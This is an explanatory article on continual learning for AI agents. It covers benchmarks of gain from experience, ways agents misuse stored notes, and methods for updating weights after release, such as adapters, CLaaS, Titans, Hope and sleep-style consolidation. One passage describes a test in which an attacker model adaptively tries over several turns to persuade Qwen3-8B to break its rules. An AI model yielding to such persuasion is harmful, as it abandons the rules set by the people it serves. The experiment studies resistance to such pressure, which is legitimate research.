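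The commenter agreed that current models would fail this test but thought future ones might pass. A higher layer can pass on its results by writing them as text. Through reinforcement learning, a model might learn to write explanations that its lower layers absorb quickly, such as analogies suited to it. This would be messy and inefficient, but so was the way people developed linear algebra. Another reader supported Byrnes, arguing that a network of D layers can carry out at most about D steps of gradient-based learning in one pass, however long its context. That reader blamed the transformer, the standard design for language models, more than imitation, and thought a design with a large, lasting internal state could in principle learn over long periods. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment at the time.

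Byrnes predicted the same result even for a context long enough to hold all ten million moves. Commenters pointed to experiments in which a network trained on records of another program's learning seemed to pick up the ability to learn. Byrnes replied that the network may only have picked up the winning strategy, just as someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a difficult opponent in a game can then do it in two. He suggested a cleaner test, in which the records stop before the other program masters the game, to see whether the network goes on to play better than anything it saw. The commenter who had cited one of these papers then agreed that its graph did not settle the matter.

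Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and reported that the network kept learning successfully until step 100. So a frozen network can imitate some kinds of learning beyond the length it trained on. But the slot-machine method only requires storing how often each machine was played and what it paid, far less than a deep Q network stores in its weights.

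A third group of respondents accepted that weights must change but thought infrequent updates would be enough. A context of ten million tokens holds about a year of speech by someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher. A model could learn from its context for three or four months, and the developer could then train the next version on the best results. Byrnes's argument does not rule this out, though he separately doubts that a closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights.

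The argument is most persuasive for learning that builds new concepts on one another for years. An invoice clerk rarely has to learn that way. An instruction such as "Leave out the logo, because the scanner misreads it" uses only ideas that every model already has, so a note can hold it. The commenter who debated linear algebra made a similar point about AI research, where the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts. Byrnes may be right about a century of science, and notes may still be enough for most office work. Tests on realistic tasks are better evidence of whether notes are enough for that work than arguments about layers.

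### How to measure what experience adds

Such a test has to measure gain, the part of an agent's score that comes from experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system on a series of related problems, once with its accumulated experience and once without. With r as the score, the gain on problem t is:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}$$

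A hard problem lowers both scores, so the difference isolates the effect of experience. To compare different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the system's average score without experience and the maximum possible score:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with}} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}$$

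Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1.00. It gains 0.15 of the 0.60 available, or 25% of its headroom. An agent with a better model might average 0.70 without experience and 0.73 with it. Its score would be higher, but it would gain only 0.03, or 10% of its headroom.

Gain can also mislead. In the disease task described below, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of any system but also the lowest score. Its attempts without notes were so poor that even bad notes improved them. An employer would want to see both the gain and the score.

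### Six tasks with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* has six domains, and the problems in each share a hidden structure that a model could not know from training but could work out from experience. Two or three experts in each field reviewed each task for realism and checked that early steps teach something useful for later ones.

| Domain | What the agent does | What it can discover | Length |
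|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | Reports which channels in a band are in use | Transmitters that go silent still exist | 90 scans |
| Software | Fixes bugs in two open-source projects | Where the code is and which tests to run | 19 bugs |
| Disease forecasting | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients with an invented disease | Factors that five studies each record differently | 20 datasets |
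| Database queries | Answers questions about an undocumented shop database | What the abbreviated names mean and which prices are in cents | 40 questions |
| Poker | Plays opponents who follow fixed rules | How each opponent can be beaten | 120 hands |
| Sales | Forecasts demand for furniture in three cities | Stable growth rates and price effects | 12 yearly rounds |

After the twentieth database question, a migration renames tables and moves some of the data, so an agent that relies on its old notes will send queries that no longer work. In poker, earlier opponents come back, so the agent can reuse what it learned about them.

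Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest keeps the entire history in the context window. A notepad lets the model keep structured notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook after every problem. They also tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which automatically summarise their history when it grows long. The table shows some of the launch results. A score of zero means the system performed as well as GPT-5.4 without any experience.

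| System | Model | Score (%) | Gain (% of headroom) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |
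| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.2 |

Even the best system captured only about a quarter of its headroom, but this understates how well it learned because no system could capture all of it. A perfect score in the database task requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question, when the agent knows nothing about the database.

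Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. The results for ACE, the most expensive system they tested, and for the GPT-5.4 notepad support this. But Mem0 tied with full history on gain when both used GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from a notepad than from its full history. Many of the margins of error are five points or more. The test design also favors full history, because the record of a few dozen problems can mostly stay in context.

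Gains depended heavily on the task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and full history, sales forecasts improved by the third round and stayed better, and the radio map kept improving as scans accumulated. The same system gained almost nothing in the software, poker and disease tasks. The notepad did best of all on sales, where a few growth rates cover much of what there is to learn and the model could also save code between rounds. Keeping notes hurt in poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it used the notepad.

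The models in this test date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones. Newer models would probably score higher, but it is less obvious that they would gain more from experience, since stronger models also do better without it.

### How agents misuse what they remember

In each recorded failure, the agent had the information it needed. In one sales run, the agent gave each round's feedback more weight than everything it had seen before. After learning that its forecasts for the year 2034 had scored 0.945, it decided that it had predicted too many sales in New York, and forecast that a king-size bed frame would sell about 230 units in each of the next five years. Its score fell to 0.936. The agent then decided that it had predicted too few, and its next forecast for the same bed frame grew by 16% a year, from 321 units to 580.

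In the disease task, an agent on its fifteenth dataset had to estimate survival for 28 patient groups defined by variables missing from that dataset, such as family history and years of education. The agent had seen these variables in earlier studies, but it dismissed the groups as belonging to a different study and gave all 28 the same survival figures. It scored barely above a method that ignores the differences between groups.

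Both are failures to use old evidence, and they arise well before the limit Byrnes describes. Neither case required a new concept. A better model could fix both without storing experience differently, which gives some support to people who expect notes to improve as models do.

Other work suggests that the problem grows as more is stored. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that external memory still involves a trade-off between keeping old skills and learning new ones. The model's weights stay intact, but old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context window, and the retrieval software can pick the wrong ones.

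Lessons from one kind of task can also hurt performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 12 rounds of code repair with recurring families of tasks. With the same lessons stored, the agent's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it retrieved only those from the same family. In 27 further series with random orderings, the separated memory scored 0.063 higher than a shared one and 0.055 higher than one that was never updated, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

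The same separation can keep an agent from combining what it knows. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studied agents that kept all their knowledge in a folder of notes and scripts while playing puzzle games whose levels change without warning. At each new level, the agents split their memory into compartments and did not reconcile old notes with new ones. They kept the rule they had worked out but threw away the script that had established it, so they had to derive things again. Stale notes made later play worse until the researchers fixed the problem.

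Wang (2026), in the company technical report *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found that improvements to the software around a model added up only when the process also protected earlier abilities. Developers of an agent's memory therefore need the same kind of regression tests as developers of a model.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied what a series of tasks must contain to reveal differences between memory designs. They built series in coding, research and language reasoning so that later tasks could reuse parts of earlier solutions, and compared them with ordinary series without that guarantee. They also built MemProbe, a memory that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences. The ordinary series barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled series separated the designs more clearly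 by how well they took in new lessons. On ordinary series and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse.

Any claim that an agent "learns on the job" depends on the tasks used to test it. Memory will look useless on a benchmark of unrelated tasks and helpful on one built around reusable parts, and office work is somewhere in between. *Continual Learning Bench* resembles Shu and colleagues' controlled series, since its designers made sure that there was something to learn. *ContinualSkillBench*, with five domains of 100 linked subtasks each, also found that working through tasks in order generally helps, by amounts that vary widely between models and domains.

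### Learning from corrections

An agent gets more feedback from ordinary work than from most benchmarks. Tablan and colleagues used this feedback to fill the rule-based memory described earlier. Their agents handled 97 simulated customer requests to a bank, four times each. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 documents that the agents could search, and a request counted as a success if the bank's records ended up exactly right.

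After each conversation, some agents received only a verdict, while others also received the correct sequence of actions if they had failed. For Mistral Large, the average success rate over the four rounds was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with the verdict alone and 17.0% with corrections. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the average from 24.8% to 39.7%. Sonnet 5 solved 48 of the 97 requests in the fourth round, up from 26 in the first.

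The agents learned more from corrections than from verdicts alone, but retained it less reliably. Mistral Large repeated a success in the next round 88% of the time when it learned from verdicts and 65% when it learned from corrections. With corrections, it tried many more difficult requests and solved 22 that the version without memory never solved in four tries, compared with five when it learned from verdicts alone.

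Each model could also use rules that the other had written. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts with a fixed copy of Sonnet 5's memory, more than with its own. Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the memory built by the much weaker Mistral Large. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep its written lessons, unlike lessons stored in the old model's weights.

The improvement is less like job experience than it looks, because the agents met the same 97 requests in every round, though the simulated customers worded them differently. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents did not simply memorise answers, since the rules also worked for another model and the agents had to recognise when each rule applied.

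Forward transfer was close to zero in the first round, which limits how far their results generalise. Agents near the end of the list already had rules from most of the earlier requests, but those rules did not help them with new ones. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each request depends on a different rule. An agent in a job like that would get better at problems it had seen, but not at new ones.

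The feedback was also perfect, and each condition ran only once. A real bank might find out months later that an answer was wrong, or might never find out. An agent that writes a firm rule from a mistaken correction would apply the mistake consistently.

### Professional work in five stages

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on a broader range of work. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role. In one, the agent works as an engineer maintaining an old processor design. It first works out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares the security review and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment before starting the next, and to pass it must meet every item on a checklist. The checklists average 19 items for the first assignment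 and 37 for the last.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the strongest of 17 systems, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one submission each. With feedback on failed attempts and a second try, it passed 47.7% and finished all five stages in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across the 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

That improvement combines the benefit of feedback with the benefit of a second attempt, and the agents kept their memory in both runs, so it is not a gain in the sense of *Continual Learning Bench*. The benchmark's designers point out that measuring what carries over between tasks would require a matched run in which the agent's memory is reset before each task. Until someone does that run, the scores mainly measure how well agents do long, connected professional work. Completion rates are low partly because one missed item ends a task and every later stage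 counts as failed.

Six models were given identical assignments in two scaffolds, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw (a scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent and manages its memory). With feedback, they passed an average of 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The model weights were the same in both, so better scaffolds have real room to help, although these two differ in more than memory. Newer models were not reliably better. In Hermes-Agent with a single submission, Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash passed 21.0%, 25.3% and 21.2% of assignments. This is a small family of cheaper models, but the result counts against the assumption that each release will make better use of experience.

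### From dozens of tasks to months of work

A person who handles 20 tasks a day does more in a week than most of these tests contain. Plain history, the strongest method in *Continual Learning Bench*, becomes harder to use as the work goes on. If each task adds c tokens to the record and the agent rereads everything each time, the reading for n tasks adds up to

$$c \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each task takes 10,000 tokens, 100 tasks fill a context window of one million tokens, and rereading the record for each new task adds up to about 50 million tokens. At 20 tasks a day, six months of work would produce 2,500 tasks and a record of 25 million tokens, more than ten times the largest windows mentioned earlier. Developers can store repeated calculations to reduce the computation needed for rereading, but the record still wouldn't fit in the window. *Grounding Agent Memory* reports that full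 histories contained reusable information, but that using them took 5.42 million tokens on one benchmark.

An agent that works for months must therefore shorten its history, and the results are mixed. Claude Code summarises automatically and still had the second-highest gain in *Continual Learning Bench*. But Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60% of the facts in an agent's context and silently dropped some of the rules it was supposed to follow. Such losses may not matter over a few dozen problems, but over a year of repeated summarising, a rule that matters once a quarter has many chances to be dropped.

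Twelve sales rounds or 19 bugs are few examples from which to find a pattern, so an agent that learns slowly might also do much better after 1,000. The radio task gives some reason to expect this, because performance rose steadily as evidence accumulated. The sales task gives less, because performance levelled off after the third round. Multiplying a gain measured over dozens of tasks by the length of a job would therefore be a guess, and it could be too high or too low.

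Neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor *Continual Learning Exam* reports how well a competent newcomer would do on the same series. A new analyst might capture 60% of the headroom in the database task, or only 20%. Without that figure, a gain of 25% doesn't show whether agents learn more slowly than people, and Patel's argument depends on that comparison.

These studies show that a frozen model can improve with experience on realistic work, so Patel's claim that models cannot get better at a job from one session to the next is too strong for models with good external memory. They also show that current agents often ignore or misapply what they have stored, and that lessons rarely help with problems of a different kind. None of the systems updated its model's weights, which Fallah, Naihin and colleagues do in *CLaaS*, so the results don't show whether weight updates would work better.

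Researchers are now extending these tests to harder work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning projects in which they write and run experiments on a fixed budget. It measures how earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it finishes. The six-month comparison with a new employee described earlier would need a much longer series of tasks. Asawa and colleagues kept their series short because longer ones cost more, take more time to run and are harder for experts to check.

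## Methods for updating a model's weights after release

To store a lesson in the model itself rather than in a notes file, a developer has to change some of the model's weights after release. The developer must decide which weights to change, what to train them on and how long the change should last. Researchers have tried adding a few extra weights for each customer, retraining on feedback from the job, building in a small network that learns while the model runs, and moving what that network learned into more permanent weights. All of these work in small experiments, mostly on models with 8 billion weights or fewer. The leading companies still freeze their main models at release, and separate weights for each user would be very expensive to run.

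### Adapters for one customer or team

In the invoice example, LoRA gave one client a small extra block of weights, known as an adapter. Where the frozen model multiplies its input by a large table of weights W, the adapted model for client c uses

$$W_c = W + A_c B_c$$

A_c is tall and thin and B_c is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter with 64 columns in A_c and 64 rows in B_c contains 524,288, about 3% as many. Training changes only the adapter, so removing it restores the original model exactly.

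A small adapter can hold only a limited amount. Fallah and colleagues cite a 2024 paper titled *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Transformer compares using an adapter to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, and says that turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual would take far too many notes.

Engram, a start-up, is trying to sell adapters that keep learning. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, described the product in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*. Engram trains one model per team on the team's documents, its conversations with AI agents and the feedback it gives them, and works with partners including Notion and Microsoft. Biderman said that such a model can use 100 tokens to answer a question that would take the best frontier models 100,000, because it doesn't have to search and reread files, but this is a vendor's claim about favourable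 cases.

Engram still leaves some knowledge in files, and Biderman thinks the hard part is deciding what belongs in the weights. A team's working habits and priorities are good candidates because no single document records them, while facts that change often are better kept in files because they are hard to correct once trained in. Engram also needs direct access to a model's weights, so open models are easiest for it to use. A customer who wants the best closed model has to rely on notes or on whatever tuning the model's owner offers.

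### Retraining on feedback from the job

An adapter that a developer trains once is as frozen as the model under it. CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", keeps retraining the adapter while the agent works. Fallah and colleagues published it in June 2026. After each task, a checking program scores what the agent did, and the system saves the record and the score in a store called a replay buffer. A second process, running in parallel, repeatedly draws a random batch from the buffer and adjusts the adapter:

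$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\tau_i, \theta_k, r_i)$$

Here θ_k is the adapter after k updates, τ_i is the record of task i, r_i is its score, and η is the step size. The function ℓ is larger when the adapter makes well-scored actions more likely and badly scored ones less likely. The system loads each new adapter into the running model without a restart.

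In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can attempt the same task many times, and the algorithm compares the attempts. A real client sends a request only once, so CLaaS keeps records in a replay buffer and uses each one in several updates. But an old record shows what an earlier version of the adapter did, so the system adjusts the record's influence according to how likely the current version is to act the same way. Fallah and colleagues found that, with one of the algorithms they tested, keeping records for up to 25 updates improved results, but keeping them for 50 made training unstable.

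The experiment tested the system on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model had to follow several complicated rules while a second model, posing as a user, tried over several turns to persuade it to break them. This attacker changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Before any learning, it followed the rules in 54.3% of cases without the adaptive attacker and 27.2% with it. The table shows averages over nine runs.

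| Method | Success on groups not yet seen (%) | Forgetting of earlier groups (points) | Final success on all groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| CLaaS with REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| CLaaS with PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| CLaaS with SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from scores. SDPO also learns from written feedback, through self-distillation. One copy of the model has the feedback in its context window and acts as the teacher, and the adapter learns to respond the same way without the feedback. This moves lessons directly from the context window into the weights, and it worked much better than learning from scores alone.

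CLaaS finished with three times the success rate of in-context learning, but in-context learning was a weak baseline. Its examples left the model slightly worse than no learning at all, and Fallah and colleagues did not test the kind of structured notes that helped agents in other benchmarks. The gain of 48 points over no learning is more informative, though it comes from one task in which a program could grade every attempt immediately. The forgetting scores cover only earlier groups of the same task, so they don't measure whether the adapter made the model worse at other skills, such as arithmetic or French. The buffer doesn't protect those skills, since it replays recent work and none of the model's original training data.

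Self-distillation has known risks. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, in which self-distillation on mathematics quickly improved the models' mathematics but cut their performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%. The teacher's extra information seems to have trained the models not to express uncertainty as they reasoned. Other groups found that training could collapse when the procedure was repeated many times, as it would be for an adapter updated daily for a year.

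The coding tool Cursor already uses feedback from users to retrain a model for one narrow job, suggesting a programmer's next edit. Its engineers wrote in September 2025 that they train the model on whether users accept its suggestions, and that it took them about two hours to release a new version and collect enough responses for the next round. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor gets a huge number of responses a day, each one arrives within seconds, and pressing a key to accept an edit is hard to misread. Most jobs lack these conditions. An agent that drafts invoices, for example, might get feedback only once, weeks later, when a client pays the wrong amount.

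### Titans: a memory that trains while the model reads

CLaaS learns after each task. Google's Titans design learns while it reads. *Titans* (2025) describes a language model with a second, small neural network inside it that works as a memory. The rest of the model stays frozen. For each token x_t, the model computes a key k_t (what to look up) and a value v_t (what to find there), and the memory network M trains to produce the value when given the key. Its error is

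$$\ell(M; x_t) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

If the memory already gives the right value, the gradient of this error is near zero and almost nothing changes. A large gradient means that the token was unexpected, and *Titans* treats the size of the gradient as a measure of surprise. With g_t for this gradient, the update has two lines:

$$s_t = \beta_t\, s_{t-1} - \gamma_t\, g_t$$

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\, M_{t-1} + s_t$$

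The first line mixes the new surprise with what remains of earlier surprise. The second line lets some of the old memory fade and adds the mixture. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should be 1. The gradient is −2, so with γ = 0.1 the first token moves the memory to 0.2. If the next token produces no gradient, β = 0.5 still moves the memory to 0.3. This carryover is useful because the details that follow a surprising event are often worth keeping even when none of them is surprising. With a forgetting rate of α = 0.1 on the second token, the memory would end at 0.28. The model learns during its original training how to set β, γ and α for each token, and therefore what to store and what to drop.

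The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. In one test, models had to retrieve a sentence-sized fact from a long text full of distractions. On the hardest version, with 16,000 tokens of text, three earlier designs that compress what they read into a fixed-size memory all scored 0%. The Titans memory scored 80.6% on its own and 95.2% when combined with ordinary attention, which lets standard language models look back at earlier text. A version that Google fine-tuned for a harder benchmark, which requires combining facts scattered through a very long document, stayed above 90% at a million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that Google had released no code and left several design choices unclear, which made such results hard for outsiders to check at first.

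Titans changes weights after release, but it does not learn on the job. Its memory normally returns to its initial state when the context ends, so a model given invoice instructions on Monday could keep them through a long session that day but would lose them by Tuesday. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because typically no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Software could save a client's memory network on Monday night and reload it in the morning, but the published tests use long documents, DNA and time series, so they don't show how well that would work over months.

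Others have since fitted similar memories to existing models instead of training new ones. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains the model on the prompt itself, since each token can be checked against the model's prediction. A full training step through every layer would be too slow, so the method calculates a simplified update from numbers the model has already computed and applies it to a few layers before the model starts its answer. *Select-TTT* (2026) tested a related method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. *Titan-Llama* (2026) replaced part of a finished model's attention over long texts with a Titans-style memory, which reduced the computation needed to run the model. It left open what would happen with a larger memory.

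### Hope: parts that learn at different speeds

A standard language model has weights that never change after release and a context that changes with every token, with nothing in between. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose to fill the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Block ℓ collects its gradients for C_ℓ steps and only then changes:

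$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \sum_{t=i-C_\ell}^{i} \eta_t\, g_t \quad \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C_\ell$$

Each block updates from token gradients at a set interval and stays unchanged in between. In a chain of three, the blocks might update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The fast block learns and forgets new material quickly, while the slow block changes only when a pattern shows up over a long stretch of tokens. If an update erases something from one block, another may still hold it, and training can restore it to the first.

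Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this principle. It combines the chain with a more flexible version of Titans, in which the rules for writing to memory also change as the model reads. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on weight-based learning. Behrouz and colleagues also converted already trained Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights by replacing the frozen blocks with multi-speed ones and then training on another 15 billion tokens.

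In the most relevant test for on-the-job learning, models learned to translate from Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training. With ordinary in-context learning, scores fell sharply after the second language, most of the way back to where they were before the model saw either. Hope kept more of what it learned as it was given more levels, and with three levels it did nearly as well on the two languages together as on each alone. The converted models also beat in-context learning and older continual learning methods at sorting short texts as new categories were added. This was tested on three datasets, one of which covers 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. Hope is weaker at precise recall. According to the essay, standard Transformers still do better than the attention-free version at finding single facts in short contexts.

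Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said people still had to feed the model neatly packaged data and work out which parts to update when. He also said that with several learning systems running at once, it would be hard to tell which one had made a mistake. In his view, a real continual learner would collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve.

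Liu is right that the tests mostly measure retention. Keeping Manchu while learning Kalamang is not evidence that a model can learn, unprompted, that a client dislikes logos. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, partly shares Liu's doubt. When an investor asked how far the work went toward continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". But forgetting a little less matters more than Liu's phrase suggests, because a model that loses little with each update can be updated many more times.

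The tests also used small models. The roboticist Chris Paxton contrasted Hope's 0.76 to 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and called Hope far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks. The converted Llama models weaken that objection somewhat, but their 8 billion weights are still less than a hundredth of the Gemini estimate.

### Sleep: moving lessons into slower weights

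Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues concede in their sleep paper that Hope's updates only postpone forgetting, because new knowledge still competes with old for the same number of weights. Their remedy gives the model spare capacity and a regular time to use it. They compare this to sleep, when the human brain moves the day's memories into longer-term storage. A cycle goes as follows:

1. **Wake.** The model handles new material, and its fast blocks change at their usual rates.
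2. **Compute.** When a fast block is due for a change, the software works out the new weights but does not apply them yet.
3. **Expand.** It switches on a small low-rank block, much like a LoRA adapter, inside the next slower block.
4. **Consolidate.** The model as it stands acts as the teacher. The student is the same model with the fast block's new weights and the added low-rank block. Only the added block trains, until the student behaves like the teacher again.
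5. **Update.** The software applies the new weights, clears out any low-rank blocks that earlier cycles had added to the fast block, and keeps the new one in the slower block.
6. **Dream.** The model writes its own practice material and trains on the best of it.

In the fourth step the student writes a text y, and training raises

$$J = (1-\lambda)\, r(y) - \lambda\, D(\text{teacher} \,\Vert\, \text{student})$$

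The last term, D, measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The reward r comes from an exercise in which the student is given the beginning of a text written by the teacher and has to complete it. The reward is higher when the student's ending has the same meaning as the teacher's and nearly the same wording. Behrouz and colleagues added the exercise because students trained on D alone had the knowledge but did not use it well.

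Dreaming adapts an earlier method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes several texts based on it. While the model writes, the software switches on a randomly chosen block unrelated to the topic, to mix in other knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would change the model most, plus a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each one. If a copy scores better on a test, the model is rewarded for the text that trained that copy and learns to write more like it.

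One experiment tested how well a model could answer questions about a passage it had learned but could no longer see. The result depended more on dreaming than on consolidation.

| Method | One passage (% correct) | 200 passages (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep, full version | 48.9 | 46.2 |

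Plain fine-tuning on 200 passages taught the model almost nothing it could use. Most of the improvement came from practice material that the model wrote for itself, which SEAL already used. The full sleep method scored two or three points higher than SEAL but still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The comparison also left out a model that can reread the passage, as a notes file would allow.

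Other results are also positive but small. On abstract puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights succeeded 80% of the time with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, a difference of three attempts out of 40, since there were only eight test puzzles with five attempts each. On the 2024 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On the 2025 questions, the model gained less than one point. A step of sleep training takes about four times as much compute as a step of plain fine-tuning. But Behrouz and colleagues found that fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep training to reach the same mathematics scores.

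Sleep partly answers Liu's objections, since the model generates much of its own training data. But researchers still choose the passages and supply the test used to identify useful dreams, and most office work has no such test. The design also seems to have a limit that the experiments were too short to reach. Faster blocks can pass on what they have learned and reset, but the slowest block has no other block to pass it to. In practice, the extra capacity is there from the start and the software switches it on gradually, so a model that worked for years would eventually use it up or need more.

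### What the leading companies had shipped by late 2026

Google has published the most on these methods, but it has not announced that Gemini uses them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible addition to future Gemini models. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the sleep method to a wider audience in October 2026, still described modern language models as "largely static" once deployed.

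Anthropic also uses the term "dreaming", but its method doesn't train weights as Google's does. *The components of agent memory* (2026), which Anthropic published in November, explains how dreaming helps Claude organise the memory it stores outside its weights and correct mistakes. The company presents this as context engineering, meaning the management of the text a model works from, so only Google's version bears on whether weight updating works.

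According to Biderman, the large companies all think about continual learning but treat it mostly as a product feature, and put their money and best people into bigger models and more reinforcement learning. He also said that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had recently called for new breakthroughs in memory and continual learning. Biderman has a reason to say that his larger rivals are focused on other things, but his description fits what they have released, which is better notes, longer contexts and new frozen versions.

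### The cost of running personal weights

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, running a separate model that had learned each user's job could be inefficient. Patel estimates that a large model runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 responses at once. A single user with a fully personal set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work.

The reason is that a chip fetches weights from memory much more slowly than it can calculate with them. Once it has fetched a weight, it can use it for every response in progress. Let r be the number of multiplications a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one weight. For a model with N_total weights, of which it uses N_active for any one token, fetching and calculating take equally long when the number of simultaneous responses is

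$$B^* = r \cdot \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

With fewer responses, the chip spends part of its time waiting for weights. Patel's example is DeepSeek V3, an open model that has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, a ratio of about 18. His figure of 2,400 therefore implies that r is about 130. According to Nvidia's specifications, its H100 chip can fetch about 3.35 trillion one-byte weights and do about 990 trillion multiplications with them per second, so r is roughly 295 and B* is over 5,000. Patel's estimate has the right order of magnitude but may be low.

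The same calculation explains why the penalty for a lone user is in the hundreds, not the thousands. A single response needs only the 37 billion active weights for each token, so the chip doesn't fetch the rest. But it uses each fetched weight once and then sits idle, so its calculating units work only 1/r of the time. The cost per token is therefore about r times higher, or 130 times on Patel's numbers and nearly 300 on Nvidia's.

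The penalty applies to writing, because a model writes one token at a time. When a model reads a prompt, it processes thousands of tokens together, and they share the fetched weights just as thousands of users would. Agents usually read far more than they write, so the total bill for an agent with personal weights would rise by less than Patel's figure. But the figure also assumes that the user keeps the chips busy. DeepSeek V3 fills the memory of at least nine H100s, so someone who sends a few requests a day would have to either pay for idle chips or wait while the software loads 671 gigabytes.

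Adapters avoid most of this extra fetching, as Patel acknowledges. The chip fetches the shared W plus each client's small A_c and B_c. For 100 clients with full personal copies, it would fetch 100 tables like the one above. With adapters 3% the size of W, it fetches the equivalent of about four. This gives companies a strong reason to make adapters work even if models turn out to learn more from full updates.

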